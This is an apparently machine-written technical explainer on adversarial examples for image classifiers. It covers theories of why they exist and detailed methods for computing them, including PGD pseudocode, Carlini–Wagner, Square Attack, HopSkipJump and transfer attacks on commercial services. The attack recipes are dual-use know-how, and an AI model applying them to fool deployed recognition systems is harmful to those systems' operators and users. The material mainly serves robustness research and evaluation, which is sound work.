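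In ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because nobody has a way to control superposition directly in such a network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's outputs from a few features at a time. It rebuilt the outputs of robust versions of ResNet18 more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Attacks also activated more features than clean images did, an average of 351 against 126 in the last layer they examined. Both findings fit their hypothesis, but neither shows that superposition made the network vulnerable.

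### How much of the input space a network calls a cat

The March 2026 study by Salvatore and colleagues, which found that an ordinary network's "cat" region varies in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, also offers an explanation of adversarial examples. If a region extends in nearly every direction, almost any image should have part of it nearby. They calculate the number of dimensions from the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the sampled images along independent directions:

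dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the result is k. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the estimate is more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one class. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the region for a string of meaningless letters has about as many dimensions as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

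This explanation fits the earlier finding that more robust networks have narrower regions. It also predicts that narrower regions lie further from a random image, which Salvatore and colleagues confirmed. Regions in the most robust networks still averaged about 250 dimensions. In a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes, the images that the search produced from noise began to look like horses, dogs or deer.

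Part of this agreement comes from the method itself, however. The search starts from random noise, which already varies in almost all 3,072 dimensions. If a network becomes confident after a small change, the samples are still mostly noise and so have a high measured dimension. A short distance could therefore produce the high dimension, rather than the reverse. Salvatore and colleagues support their reading with a simplified model in which the region is an ellipsoid. As its dimension rises, the squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. That is still a distance of about 7, four times the largest L2 change that the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows, so the model reproduces the trend but does not explain why such small perturbations succeed.

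### Which accounts conflict

The linear account is compatible with most of the others. It explains how small changes add up, while Ilyas and colleagues' account explains why training would give weight to patterns that small changes can reverse. The linear account also fits the dimension study, because a linear classifier assigns half of the input space to each class, and each half has as many dimensions as the full space.

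Explanations conflict most sharply over whether the main cause lies in the data or in the network. Gorton and Lewis reinterpret the relabelling experiment, arguing that the perturbations activate mixtures of useful features that interfere inside the network, and that a new network can learn from those mixtures. If so, the data need not contain invisible patterns. But the stripe example shows that a classifier can be vulnerable when it has only one faint cue to use and no other features to pack in with it, so superposition cannot be the only cause. The theorem on untrained networks and Nakkiran's examples show that invisible patterns in the data cannot be the only cause either.

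Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features would not explain why a robust network's whole region shrinks. They also disagree with explanations based on the number of input values, which is the same for robust and non-robust networks. The experiment that removed non-robust features supports this second objection, since it produced a more robust network without changing image size.

The accounts also differ in what they predict would help.

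| Proposed cause | What should make a network more robust |
|---|---|
| Nearly linear response | Functions that stay flat around each training image |
| Non-robust features | Training data, or a training method, that makes these features useless |
| Errors in high dimensions | An extremely low error rate, including on noisy images |
| Superposition | More dimensions for the same number of features |
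| High-dimensional class regions | Training that narrows the regions |

Comparing networks of different widths would be a useful way to test whether superposition or non-robust features are the main cause. If superposition is, a much wider network should become more robust under ordinary training, provided it uses the extra dimensions to separate its features. Width should help little if the main cause is non-robust features, because the wider network still gains accuracy by using them. Weight decay complicates the comparison, since Stevinson and colleagues found that it can leave a wide layer with only a few effective dimensions.

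## How is a perturbation computed when the model is fully known?

For a white-box attacker, finding a harmful change is an optimisation problem, and researchers set it up in two ways. A smallest-change attack looks for the shortest perturbation that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the model misclassifying x + δ

A fixed-budget attack looks for the most damaging perturbation of a permitted size:

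maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In both cases every value of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1, or the result is not an image.

If the smallest change that makes the model fail on an image has size 0.02, the model fails at every budget from 0.02 upwards, so one search for the smallest change covers all budgets. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each budget ε, but it can also find the smallest change if the attacker keeps lowering ε until the attack fails. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) lowered ε in this way to rank both kinds of attack on one scale.

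### An image with three values

Suppose an image has only three values, x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.4), and a logistic classifier gives them the weights w = (2, −3, 1). The score is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.5. The classifier converts a score s into the probability of class A, 1/(1 + e^−s), which is 62% here. It labels the image A whenever the score is above zero. If A is correct, the attacker has to lower the score by at least 0.5.

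The smallest change that reaches the boundary depends on the norm. In L2, it changes each value in proportion to its weight, and its length is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, 0.5/√14, or about 0.134. In L-infinity, only the largest change counts, so the attacker moves all three values by the same amount, 0.5/(2 + 3 + 1), or about 0.083. In L0, changing one value is enough, and the second needs the smallest change because it has the largest weight.

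| Change to the image | L2 size | L-infinity size | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.071, 0.107, −0.036), shortest in L2 | 0.134 | 0.107 | 0 |
| (−0.083, 0.083, −0.083), shortest in L-infinity | 0.144 | 0.083 | 0 |
| (0, 0.167, 0), one value only | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 |
| (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1), a sign step of 0.1 | 0.173 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

A score of 0 is exactly on the boundary, so a slightly larger change flips the answer. No such formula exists for a real network, and the attacks below approximate one in different ways.

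### L-BFGS and DeepFool

The condition that the model must give a wrong label is hard to optimise because it is either true or false and has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. For a chosen wrong label t, they solved

minimise c‖δ‖ + L(f(x + δ), t)

The constant c controls how strongly the length of the change is penalized. If c is too high, the best solution leaves the image almost unchanged and the attack fails, and if it is too low, the change is longer than necessary. They therefore solved the problem for a series of values of c. Their paper describes a search for the smallest c that works, but since c multiplies the length, the largest c that works gives the shortest change. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimization routine that estimates a function's curvature from recent gradients and keeps every value within set limits.

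This procedure gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest harmful change, because a neural network's loss is not convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest region). If the loss were convex, the procedure would find the true minimum. It was also slow, taking more than 50 seconds per image for one CIFAR-10 network on a 2015 laptop.

That timing comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, whose own method needed 1.1 seconds on the same network. DeepFool uses the formula for a linear classifier, δ = −s·w/‖w‖², and treats the network as linear near the current image:

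1. Compute the score of each class and its gradient at the current image.
2. For each wrong class, take the gap between its score and that of the original answer. Divide the gap by the length of its gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary with that class.
3. Move to the nearest estimated boundary.
4. If the answer has not changed, repeat from the new image.

DeepFool then lengthens the final perturbation by 2%, because the steps tend to end on the boundary rather than beyond it. In the three-value example, a single step gives the first row of the table, and the extra 2% takes the score to −0.01. If the attacker applied the same step to the classifier's probability, which is a curved function of the input, the first step would be 0.139 long instead of 0.134. Curvature makes each step slightly inaccurate, so DeepFool repeats the steps on a network.

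DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On the CIFAR-10 network above, its average change was 2.3% of the image's L2 length, compared with 2.4% for L-BFGS and 12% for the fast gradient sign method. The last comparison overstates DeepFool's advantage, because a sign step is not designed to be short in L2 and because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. When they measured both methods in L-infinity, the fast gradient sign method's change was about three times as large as DeepFool's, down from about five times in L2.

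DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses a boundary, even if a smaller perturbation would also cross one. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) keeps the linear approximation but adds steps back towards the original image and restarts from random points near it. Each iteration uses two forward passes, which compute the model's output, and one backward pass, which computes a gradient.

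### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the idea of a penalty but tested which version of it worked best. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c·g(x + δ)

where c now multiplies the term for misclassification, so a higher c puts more weight on causing the error. The function g is the margin loss:

g(x′) = max( highest score of any class other than t − score of t, −κ )

The scores here are logits, which the network converts into probabilities in its last step. With κ = 0, the margin loss is positive until the target class t has the highest score and zero from then on, so moving further from the original no longer reduces it. With a higher κ, the search continues until the network makes the error with more confidence.

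In the three-value example, g equals the score while the score is above zero. Minimizing the objective then lowers the score by 7c, up to a maximum of 0.5. At c = 0.05, the score falls only to 0.15 and the attack fails. At c = 1/14, or about 0.071, the attack reaches the boundary with the shortest possible change, 0.134, and any higher c gives the same solution. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the target's probability, instead keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer. With that loss and c = 1, the minimum is at a distance of 0.445, more than three times as far as necessary.

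Choosing c carefully could correct this in the example, but doing so is harder in a network. Carlini and Wagner measured the gradient of the usual loss at about 2^−20 around the original image and 2^−1 at the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later. On MNIST, with randomly chosen target classes, both losses always produced an adversarial example, but the average L2 distance was 4.35 with the usual loss and 3.47 with the margin loss.

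The second change concerns the limits on each value. Clipping values back to the range from 0 to 1 can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each value of the altered image as

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(uᵢ) + 1)

and searched over u. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any u gives a valid value: 0 gives 0.5, for instance, and 3 gives 0.998. This made the attack compatible with Adam, a widely used optimiser, but it barely affected the quality of the result. With the margin loss, clipping after each step gave an average distance of 3.41, marginally better than 3.47.

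The attack finds c by binary search. To compare loss functions, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps in each. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, and when c was above 1 it always succeeded but found larger changes. For 70% of images, the smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best they found, and for 98% it was within 30%.

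An ordinary image file cannot record changes this small, because it stores each value as a whole brightness step. On ImageNet, the average untargeted L2 distance was 0.32, or about a sixth of a step per value if spread evenly over an image's 268,203 values. The attack therefore rounded each value to a whole step and, if that undid the error, adjusted single values until the error returned.

Carlini and Wagner needed a different penalty for the L-infinity norm, because it depends only on the largest change. Gradient descent reduces that change while another grows past it, then alternates between the two. They penalised every change above a threshold τ, and lowered τ by a tenth each time all the changes fell below it.

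These were the strongest results available in 2016. The attacks succeeded on every image tested, in all three norms. On ImageNet, the L2 distance was 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. An average L-infinity distance of 0.004, or one brightness step, was enough to cause an untargeted error, and 0.01 was enough to produce the label the network had ranked least likely. The L-infinity distances were only comparable to those of earlier attacks, and the advantage in that norm was mainly a higher success rate. The L2 and L-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than previous ones, though none took more than a few minutes per image.

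### One step within a fixed budget

Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to train networks on adversarial examples, which requires new ones throughout training, and L-BFGS was too expensive for that. Their fast gradient sign method needs one gradient:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1, so every value moves by the full ε.

For the three-value image, the gradient of the loss is (−0.76, 1.13, −0.38), and its signs are (−, +, −). Moving each value by 0.1 in the direction of its sign gives the image (0.4, 0.4, 0.3). The score is now 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.1, so the classifier gives the wrong answer, and the probability of A drops from 62% to 47.5%. Because the score is linear, no other change within that budget lowers it further. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and at a budget of 0.25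 its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

For other models the step is only an approximation, but it was still effective. At the same budget, a simple classifier for all ten digits misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A convolutional network for CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15% at a budget of 0.1, although the team had rescaled those images, so 0.1 is not a tenth of the usual range.

The method's weakness is that it chooses the whole step using the gradient at the original image, but the gradient may point elsewhere further along the step. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured the effect on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A single step of 2/255 halved the accuracy of Inception v3, a leading network at the time. Larger steps reduced accuracy little further until they reached 32/255, and beyond that it fell mostly because the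 changes destroyed the image.

Their remedy, the basic iterative method, takes many small sign steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Each step changed every value by one brightness level, and they then clipped any value that had moved more than ε from the original. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε in brightness levels, so a budget of 8 levels gives ten steps. This produced more errors than the single step at budgets below 48 levels. They also ran a targeted version that lowers the loss for the class the network rates least likely. On ImageNet, this gives more informative mistakes, such as labelling a dog as an airplane, where an untargeted attack may only confuse two breeds of sled dog.

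### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the iterative method into the standard fixed-budget attack. They pointed out that it is a form of projected gradient descent, or PGD, a general technique for optimising within limits, and began each run at a random point within the budget. For L-infinity, the attack works as follows:

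```
repeat R times                            (restarts)
    δ ← random values between −ε and ε    (random start)
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    repeat T times
        g ← gradient of L(f(x + δ), y) with respect to the input
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)               (step of size α)
        δ ← clip(δ, −ε, ε)                (projection)
        δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x         (valid image)
        if the model misclassifies x + δ, return x + δ
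return "no adversarial example found"
```

The projection moves a point that has left the permitted region back to the nearest point inside it. Under an L-infinity budget, it clips the change to each value separately. Suppose the attack on the three-value image has a budget of 0.1, takes steps of 0.06 and, for simplicity, starts from the original. The first step changes the values by (−0.06, 0.06, −0.06) and lowers the score to 0.14. The second brings the total change to (−0.12, 0.12, −0.12), which exceeds the budget, so the attack clips it to (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1), and the score becomes −0.1. A single step of 0.1 gives the same result because the gradient of a logistic classifier has the same signs everywhere. Under an L2 budget, the projection multiplies the whole perturbation by ε/‖δ‖ whenever its length exceeds ε.

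The step size α must be large enough for the attack to cross the permitted region. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. They used seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255 during training on CIFAR-10. The seven steps total 14/255, slightly less than the 16/255 between opposite edges of the region.

A search can get stuck at a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss even though a perturbation with a higher loss exists elsewhere. Random starts and restarts are used to reduce this risk. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

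Their own results show that more computation still helped somewhat. These are the accuracies of two networks that they had trained to resist PGD, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | not reported | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | not reported | 45.8% |
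| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | not reported |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | not reported |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |

A single sign step cut an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that moving to 100 steps without restarts lowered a robust CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator using 1,000 restarts brought it down to 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 images. Restarts can matter even when the final losses are similar, because the model is so close to an error on some images that a slightly higher loss is enough to cause one.

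### Choosing the step size automatically

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identified three faults in ordinary PGD. The result depends heavily on the step size, which the user must choose. The loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, so a longer run may add nothing. PGD also continues in the same way whether or not it is making progress.

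Auto-PGD, a replacement for standard PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole allowed region. It checks its progress at preset, increasingly frequent intervals (after 22, 41, 57 and so on in a run of 100 iterations). It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. It then continues from the best point found so far. It also adds momentum, so each move partly continues the last one. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

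Croce and Hein also replaced the loss. When a model is almost certain of the correct answer, the gradient of the usual loss can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD then has no direction to follow. The margin loss avoids this, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Their difference of logits ratio divides the margin by another gap:

−(correct score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

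With scores of 5, 3 and 1, the ratio is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes neither the model's answers nor the ratio, but it makes the gradient of the usual loss round to zero.

On 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness, average robust accuracy with the usual loss was 54.84% under the fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best, and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. With the new loss, the figures were 50.47% and 48.53%. Changing the loss therefore lowered accuracy more on these models than automating the step size did, although automation also spares the user a choice that is easy to get wrong.

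### Changing only a few pixels

L0 attacks, also called sparse attacks, may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. The attacker has to choose which pixels to change and what values to give them, and there are an enormous number of possible choices. The gradient is also less helpful because it describes the effect of tiny changes, whereas a sparse attack may turn a pixel from black to white.

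In the three-value example, the gradient is still reliable because the score is linear. Setting the first value to 0 lowers the score to −0.5, setting the second to 1 lowers it to −1.6, and setting the third to 0 leaves it at 0.1. The attacker should therefore change the second value, and changing the third alone cannot succeed.

An early method, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, uses gradients to rank pairs of pixels and repeatedly changes the highest-ranked pair. Carlini and Wagner could not run it on ImageNet because the images have too many pixel pairs. Their own L0 attack starts with an L2 attack on the whole image, then uses the gradient to find the pixel whose change contributed least and permanently restores it. It repeats both steps on the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, this changed 13 pixels on average, compared with 58 for the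 saliency method. Carlini and Wagner found the sparse changes to MNIST digits noticeable, so an attack that alters few pixels is not necessarily imperceptible.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured how well gradients can guide a sparse attack. On nine CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between the predicted and actual effect of changing one more pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five ImageNet models it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04, so the predicted size of the effect was close to useless. The paper's attack, GRS, uses the gradient to propose which pixels to swap and which extreme value to give each new one, but keeps a swap only if the true loss improves.

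A simplified calculation in the same paper shows why this check matters. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are useful to the attacker, who may change 20 pixels and needs ten of those to be useful. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every move succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps, while one that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

The current standard for testing sparse robustness combines two versions of a sparse PGD attack with a random search. In 17 of 18 test settings, GRS alone was stronger than this combination or within one percentage point of it. GRS needs 10,000 gradient computations per image, while the combination needs up to 20,000, plus 10,000 forward passes.

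### Which methods are standard in 2026

Most of these attacks are still in use, but for different purposes. In a typical fixed-budget evaluation, *CARD* (2026) tests CIFAR-10 models with the fast gradient sign method, 20 steps of PGD, 20 steps on the Carlini and Wagner margin loss, and AutoAttack, which includes two versions of Auto-PGD. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step and serves mainly as a weak baseline. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that even PGD tends to overestimate robustness when used alone.

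In AttackBench, the broadest comparison, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They scored each attack by how close it came, across all perturbation budgets, to the smallest successful perturbation that any attack had found for each image, with 100% a perfect match. On CIFAR-10 with L-infinity perturbations, a targeted version of Auto-PGD scored highest, at 97.6%. The basic iterative method of 2016 reached 94.6%, the one-step fast gradient sign method 62.9%, and DeepFool 46.8%. Most of the improvement since 2014 therefore came from taking many steps instead of one.

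In L2, DDN led. It shrinks its budget after each success and enlarges it after each failure. On CIFAR-10 it tied with Auto-PGD at 92.9%. The Carlini and Wagner attack did not make the top five in any norm, though the limit on passes made its search much shorter than the original. Its margin loss has stayed in wider use than the full procedure. In L0, σ-zero led with 98.4%, but AttackBench covers only gradient-based attacks, so it left out random search. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared σ-zero with the standard sparse combination at fixed budgets on CIFAR-10 and found that σ-zero left at least 1.8 times as many images unbroken.

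An attack's performance depends on its implementation as well as its method. On ImageNet, one library's version of Auto-PGD scored 97% under the L-infinity norm, while the original code scored 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the default loss, which was the logit ratio in the library and the usual loss in the original. The leading attacks all ignored the raw size of the gradient when choosing how far to move, and they reduced the step size as the search went on.

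The cost of an attack depends mainly on how many gradients it computes. These are the maximum numbers for one image, and many attacks stop earlier if they succeed:

| Attack | Gradient computations |
|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 1 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 |
| Auto-PGD, one run of 100 iterations | 100 |
| Auto-PGD, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | 900 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 |
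| GRS, for sparse changes | 10,000 |
| Carlini and Wagner, as in their 2016 comparison of losses | 200,000 |

For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a 20-step PGD attack needs up to 200,000 gradients, and Auto-PGD aimed at nine classes needs up to nine million. On large models, this takes enough computation to affect how researchers test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, evaluates its CIFAR models on only a quarter of the test images to save computation.

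## How is a perturbation found when the model's inside is hidden?

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights cannot compute its gradients, so they cannot run white-box attacks on it directly. The three alternatives differ in what the attacker must be able to observe. A transfer attack requires no outputs from the target. The attacker makes the example on a surrogate, a model whose weights they do have, and relies on the example also fooling the target. In a score-based attack, the attacker sends the target many altered images and reads the probability it gives each class. In a decision-based attack, the attacker also sends many altered images but reads only the predicted label.

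Each image sent to the target is a query, and an attacker has reason to limit the number of queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) point out in *HopSkipJumpAttack* that online services charge for queries, limit their rate (Google's image service then allowed 1,800 a minute) and may treat a burst of near-identical images as fraud.

### Transfer from a surrogate model

Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer in 2013 by splitting the MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half, and a third network on the other half. They then altered test images until the first network got every one wrong, and showed them to the other two. These are the error rates:

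| Change to the test images | Different size, same half | Same size, other half |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, average size 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The same adversarial changes, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The jump between the first and third rows makes sense given how the attack works. A search for the smallest change stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary. Another network's boundary may lie slightly further out, so a larger change in the same direction often crosses both.

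*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) repeated the exercise on ImageNet with five networks and 100 images that all five classified correctly. Untargeted examples made on one network cut the accuracy of the others to between 5% and 39%. Targeted examples hardly transferred, and a second network gave the attacker's chosen label at most 4% of the time.

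They addressed this by attacking an ensemble of four networks. They averaged the networks' probabilities, searched for a change that raised the average for the target label, and tested the result on a fifth network. The fifth network now gave the target label for 11% to 46% of the images, depending on which network was held out. When the ensemble attacks were untargeted, aiming for any wrong label, the held-out network's accuracy was at most 6%. An example that works on four networks is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them.

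These perturbations were large, with a root mean square change of about 23 brightness steps for the single-network attacks and about 30 for the targeted ensemble attacks. A budget of 8/255 allows at most 8. Liu and colleagues could fool a surrogate with changes below 2 steps, but those examples transferred poorly.

They also looked at why transfer happens. Goodfellow's group had attributed it to models learning similar weights, which should give them similar gradients. On ImageNet, however, the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles. The boundaries around the correct class still lined up well in the two-dimensional slices of input space they plotted, so a step that left the correct region of one network tended to leave the others' too. The slices contained at most 21 of the 1,000 labels, which helps explain why a single gradient direction so rarely leads to a chosen label.

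The team then sent its targeted examples to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing anything about its model or training data. Of the examples made on the ensemble, 76% received labels irrelevant to the picture and 18% received labels close to the target. For examples made on a single network, the figures were 57% and 2%. The team judged relevance itself, since Clarifai's labels did not match ImageNet's.

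### Momentum and random transformations

Taking many steps makes an attack stronger on the surrogate but can make it weaker on other models. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe this as overfitting to the surrogate. Their remedy is to keep a running total of past gradients and step in the direction of its signs:

g ← μ·g + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁, then δ ← δ + α·sign(g)

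Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm stops one large gradient from dominating, and μ sets how much of the previous g carries over to the next step. Directions that recur across steps build up in g and soon outweigh those that appear only once.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, borrowed a remedy for overfitting from ordinary training, where developers randomly resize or crop the images. At each step, with a probability of one half, their attack slightly enlarges the image by a random amount and pads it with a black border before computing the gradient. A perturbation that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place gains little from such steps, so the search favours sturdier ones. They made examples on Inception v3 with a budget of 15/255 and measured how often each network got them wrong:

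| Attack | Inception v3 itself | Inception v4 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 64.6% | 23.5% | 3.6% |
| Many steps | 99.9% | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Many steps, random transformations | 99.9% | 35.5% | 2.8% |
| Many steps, momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 4.7% |
| Many steps, both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 7.0% |

The two techniques together more than quadruple the success rate on Inception v4. They achieve much less against the last network, whose training included adversarial examples generated on other models. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that random resizing can reduce transfer when the surrogate is a robust model, although earlier work had treated such transformations as broadly helpful.

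### Searching with the output probabilities

An attacker who sees probabilities can estimate the gradient by changing each input value slightly and measuring how the probability changes. In the earlier three-value example, the classifier gives class A a probability of 62.25%. Raising the first value alone by 0.01 changes that to 62.71%, raising the second alone gives 61.54%, and raising the third alone gives 62.48%. These changes are almost exactly proportional to the classifier's weights, which are 2, −3 and 1. This takes four queries, one for the original input and one for each changed value. A CIFAR-10 image would need 3,073 queries for a single gradient, and an attack needs many gradients. Practical methods use fewer queries by testing random directions or changing whole blocks of pixels together.

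Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, gave up estimating the gradient altogether. Their L-infinity attack is a random search:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour up or down by the full budget ε, at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, choose up or down at random, and set every value in the square to ε above or below the original.
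3. Query the model. Keep the square if it narrows the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat, using smaller squares as the search goes on, until the model gives a wrong answer or the queries run out.

In an image 224 pixels wide, the squares start at about 50 pixels a side and shrink to 3 over a full run of 10,000 queries. The attack keeps every value of the perturbation at the edge of the budget, where successful L-infinity perturbations usually lie, unless that would push a pixel value outside the valid range.

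Square perturbations suit convolutional networks because these networks' filters, which are small sets of weights, are also square. If the attacker may change 36 pixels and the filter covers 3 by 3, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete filter positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 2 by 18 strip contains none. In tests on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Grouping the same number of pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and giving each colour a single sign within the square reduced it to 73.

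Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the attack with others on three ordinary ImageNet networks. Bandits estimates gradients, while SignHunter searches for the best sign for each block of pixels. The table gives the average number of queries for successful untargeted attacks:

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 | 727 | 394 |
| SignHunter | 471 | 129 | 95 |
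| Square Attack | 197 | 73 | 31 |

Square Attack failed on at most 0.3% of images, but its perturbation budget was 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps, which is about three times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. The search takes much longer with a smaller budget or a robust model. On the robust MNIST network of Mądry's team, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.25%, almost matching the best white-box result of 88.13%, but it used up to 50 runs of 20,000 queries per image.

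Square Attack never uses a gradient, so it can also succeed where gradients are misleading. When the team measured changes to MNIST digits in L2 instead, with a budget of 2, projected gradient descent with 100 restarts left the same network with 59.8% accuracy, while one run of Square Attack left it with 16.7%. AutoAttack, the standard test suite, includes Square Attack for this reason.

### Walking along the boundary

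With only a label to go on, most small changes to an image teach the attacker nothing, because the label stays the same. The label is informative only near the boundary, where a tiny change can flip it. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore start from an image that the model already gets wrong and work back towards the original. Their Boundary Attack runs as follows:

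1. Start from random noise that the model does not label as the original class. For a targeted attack, start from a real image of the target class.
2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original image.
3. If the model still gives the wrong answer, take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if the answer is still wrong, and otherwise go back and try another direction.

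The attack adjusts its step sizes. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of a sideways step, about half of those steps should stay on the wrong side. A much lower share means the steps are too long. The attack stops when it can no longer move closer to the original image.

On ResNet-50, the label-only attack used by Brendel and colleagues produced perturbations with a median squared L2 distance less than half that of the Carlini and Wagner attack at its default settings, and a third larger than DeepFool's. Labels alone are therefore enough to find perturbations about as small as those from white-box methods. Brendel and colleagues also used the attack on two of Clarifai's models, which recognise brands and celebrities.

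The main drawback of the Boundary Attack is that it needs too many queries for practical use, according to Chen and colleagues. They point out that it discards every failed step, although a failure also shows which side of the boundary a point is on. HopSkipJump uses both outcomes. It repeatedly halves the interval between a misclassified image and the original until it reaches the boundary, so ten queries locate the crossing to within a thousandth of the starting distance. It then tries a set of small random changes around that point and averages them, reversing the sign of each change that leaves the model's answer correct. The average points roughly straight across the boundary into the misclassified region. The attack takes a step in that direction, then halves the interval back towards the original again.

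By a rough calculation, an estimate from 100 labels has a cosine similarity of about 0.14 to the true direction if the boundary is flat and the image has 3,072 values. The similarity rises to about 0.41 with 1,000 labels and about 0.82 with 10,000. A single estimate from 1,000 labels takes more than 13 times as many queries as an average Square Attack on ResNet-50, and HopSkipJump needs a new estimate at every iteration. Even so, *Back in Black* (2021) reports that HopSkipJump did better than its predecessor, the Boundary Attack, against several MNIST defences when both had the same number of queries.

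*ADBA* (2024) saves further queries by not locating the boundary exactly. It compares two directions by trying both at the same distance from the original. If only one of them fools the model, that direction is better. Attackers can also combine queries with a surrogate model. One variant of the Boundary Attack uses the surrogate's gradient to choose which steps to try. This reduces the number of queries, but how well it works depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target.

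### One perturbation for many images

All these attacks compute a new change for each image. A universal perturbation is a single δ that fools the model on many images at once. Finding one means maximising the average loss over a collection of images:

maximise the average over (x, y) of L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A linear classifier shows how this is possible. In the three-value example, the change (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) lowers every image's score by 0.6, as long as all values stay in the valid range, so it fools the classifier on every image of class A with a score below 0.6. Deep networks are less regular, but Liu and colleagues note that Moosavi-Dezfooli's group found universal perturbations for ImageNet networks in 2016, and that the altered images also fooled other networks. That work covered only untargeted errors.

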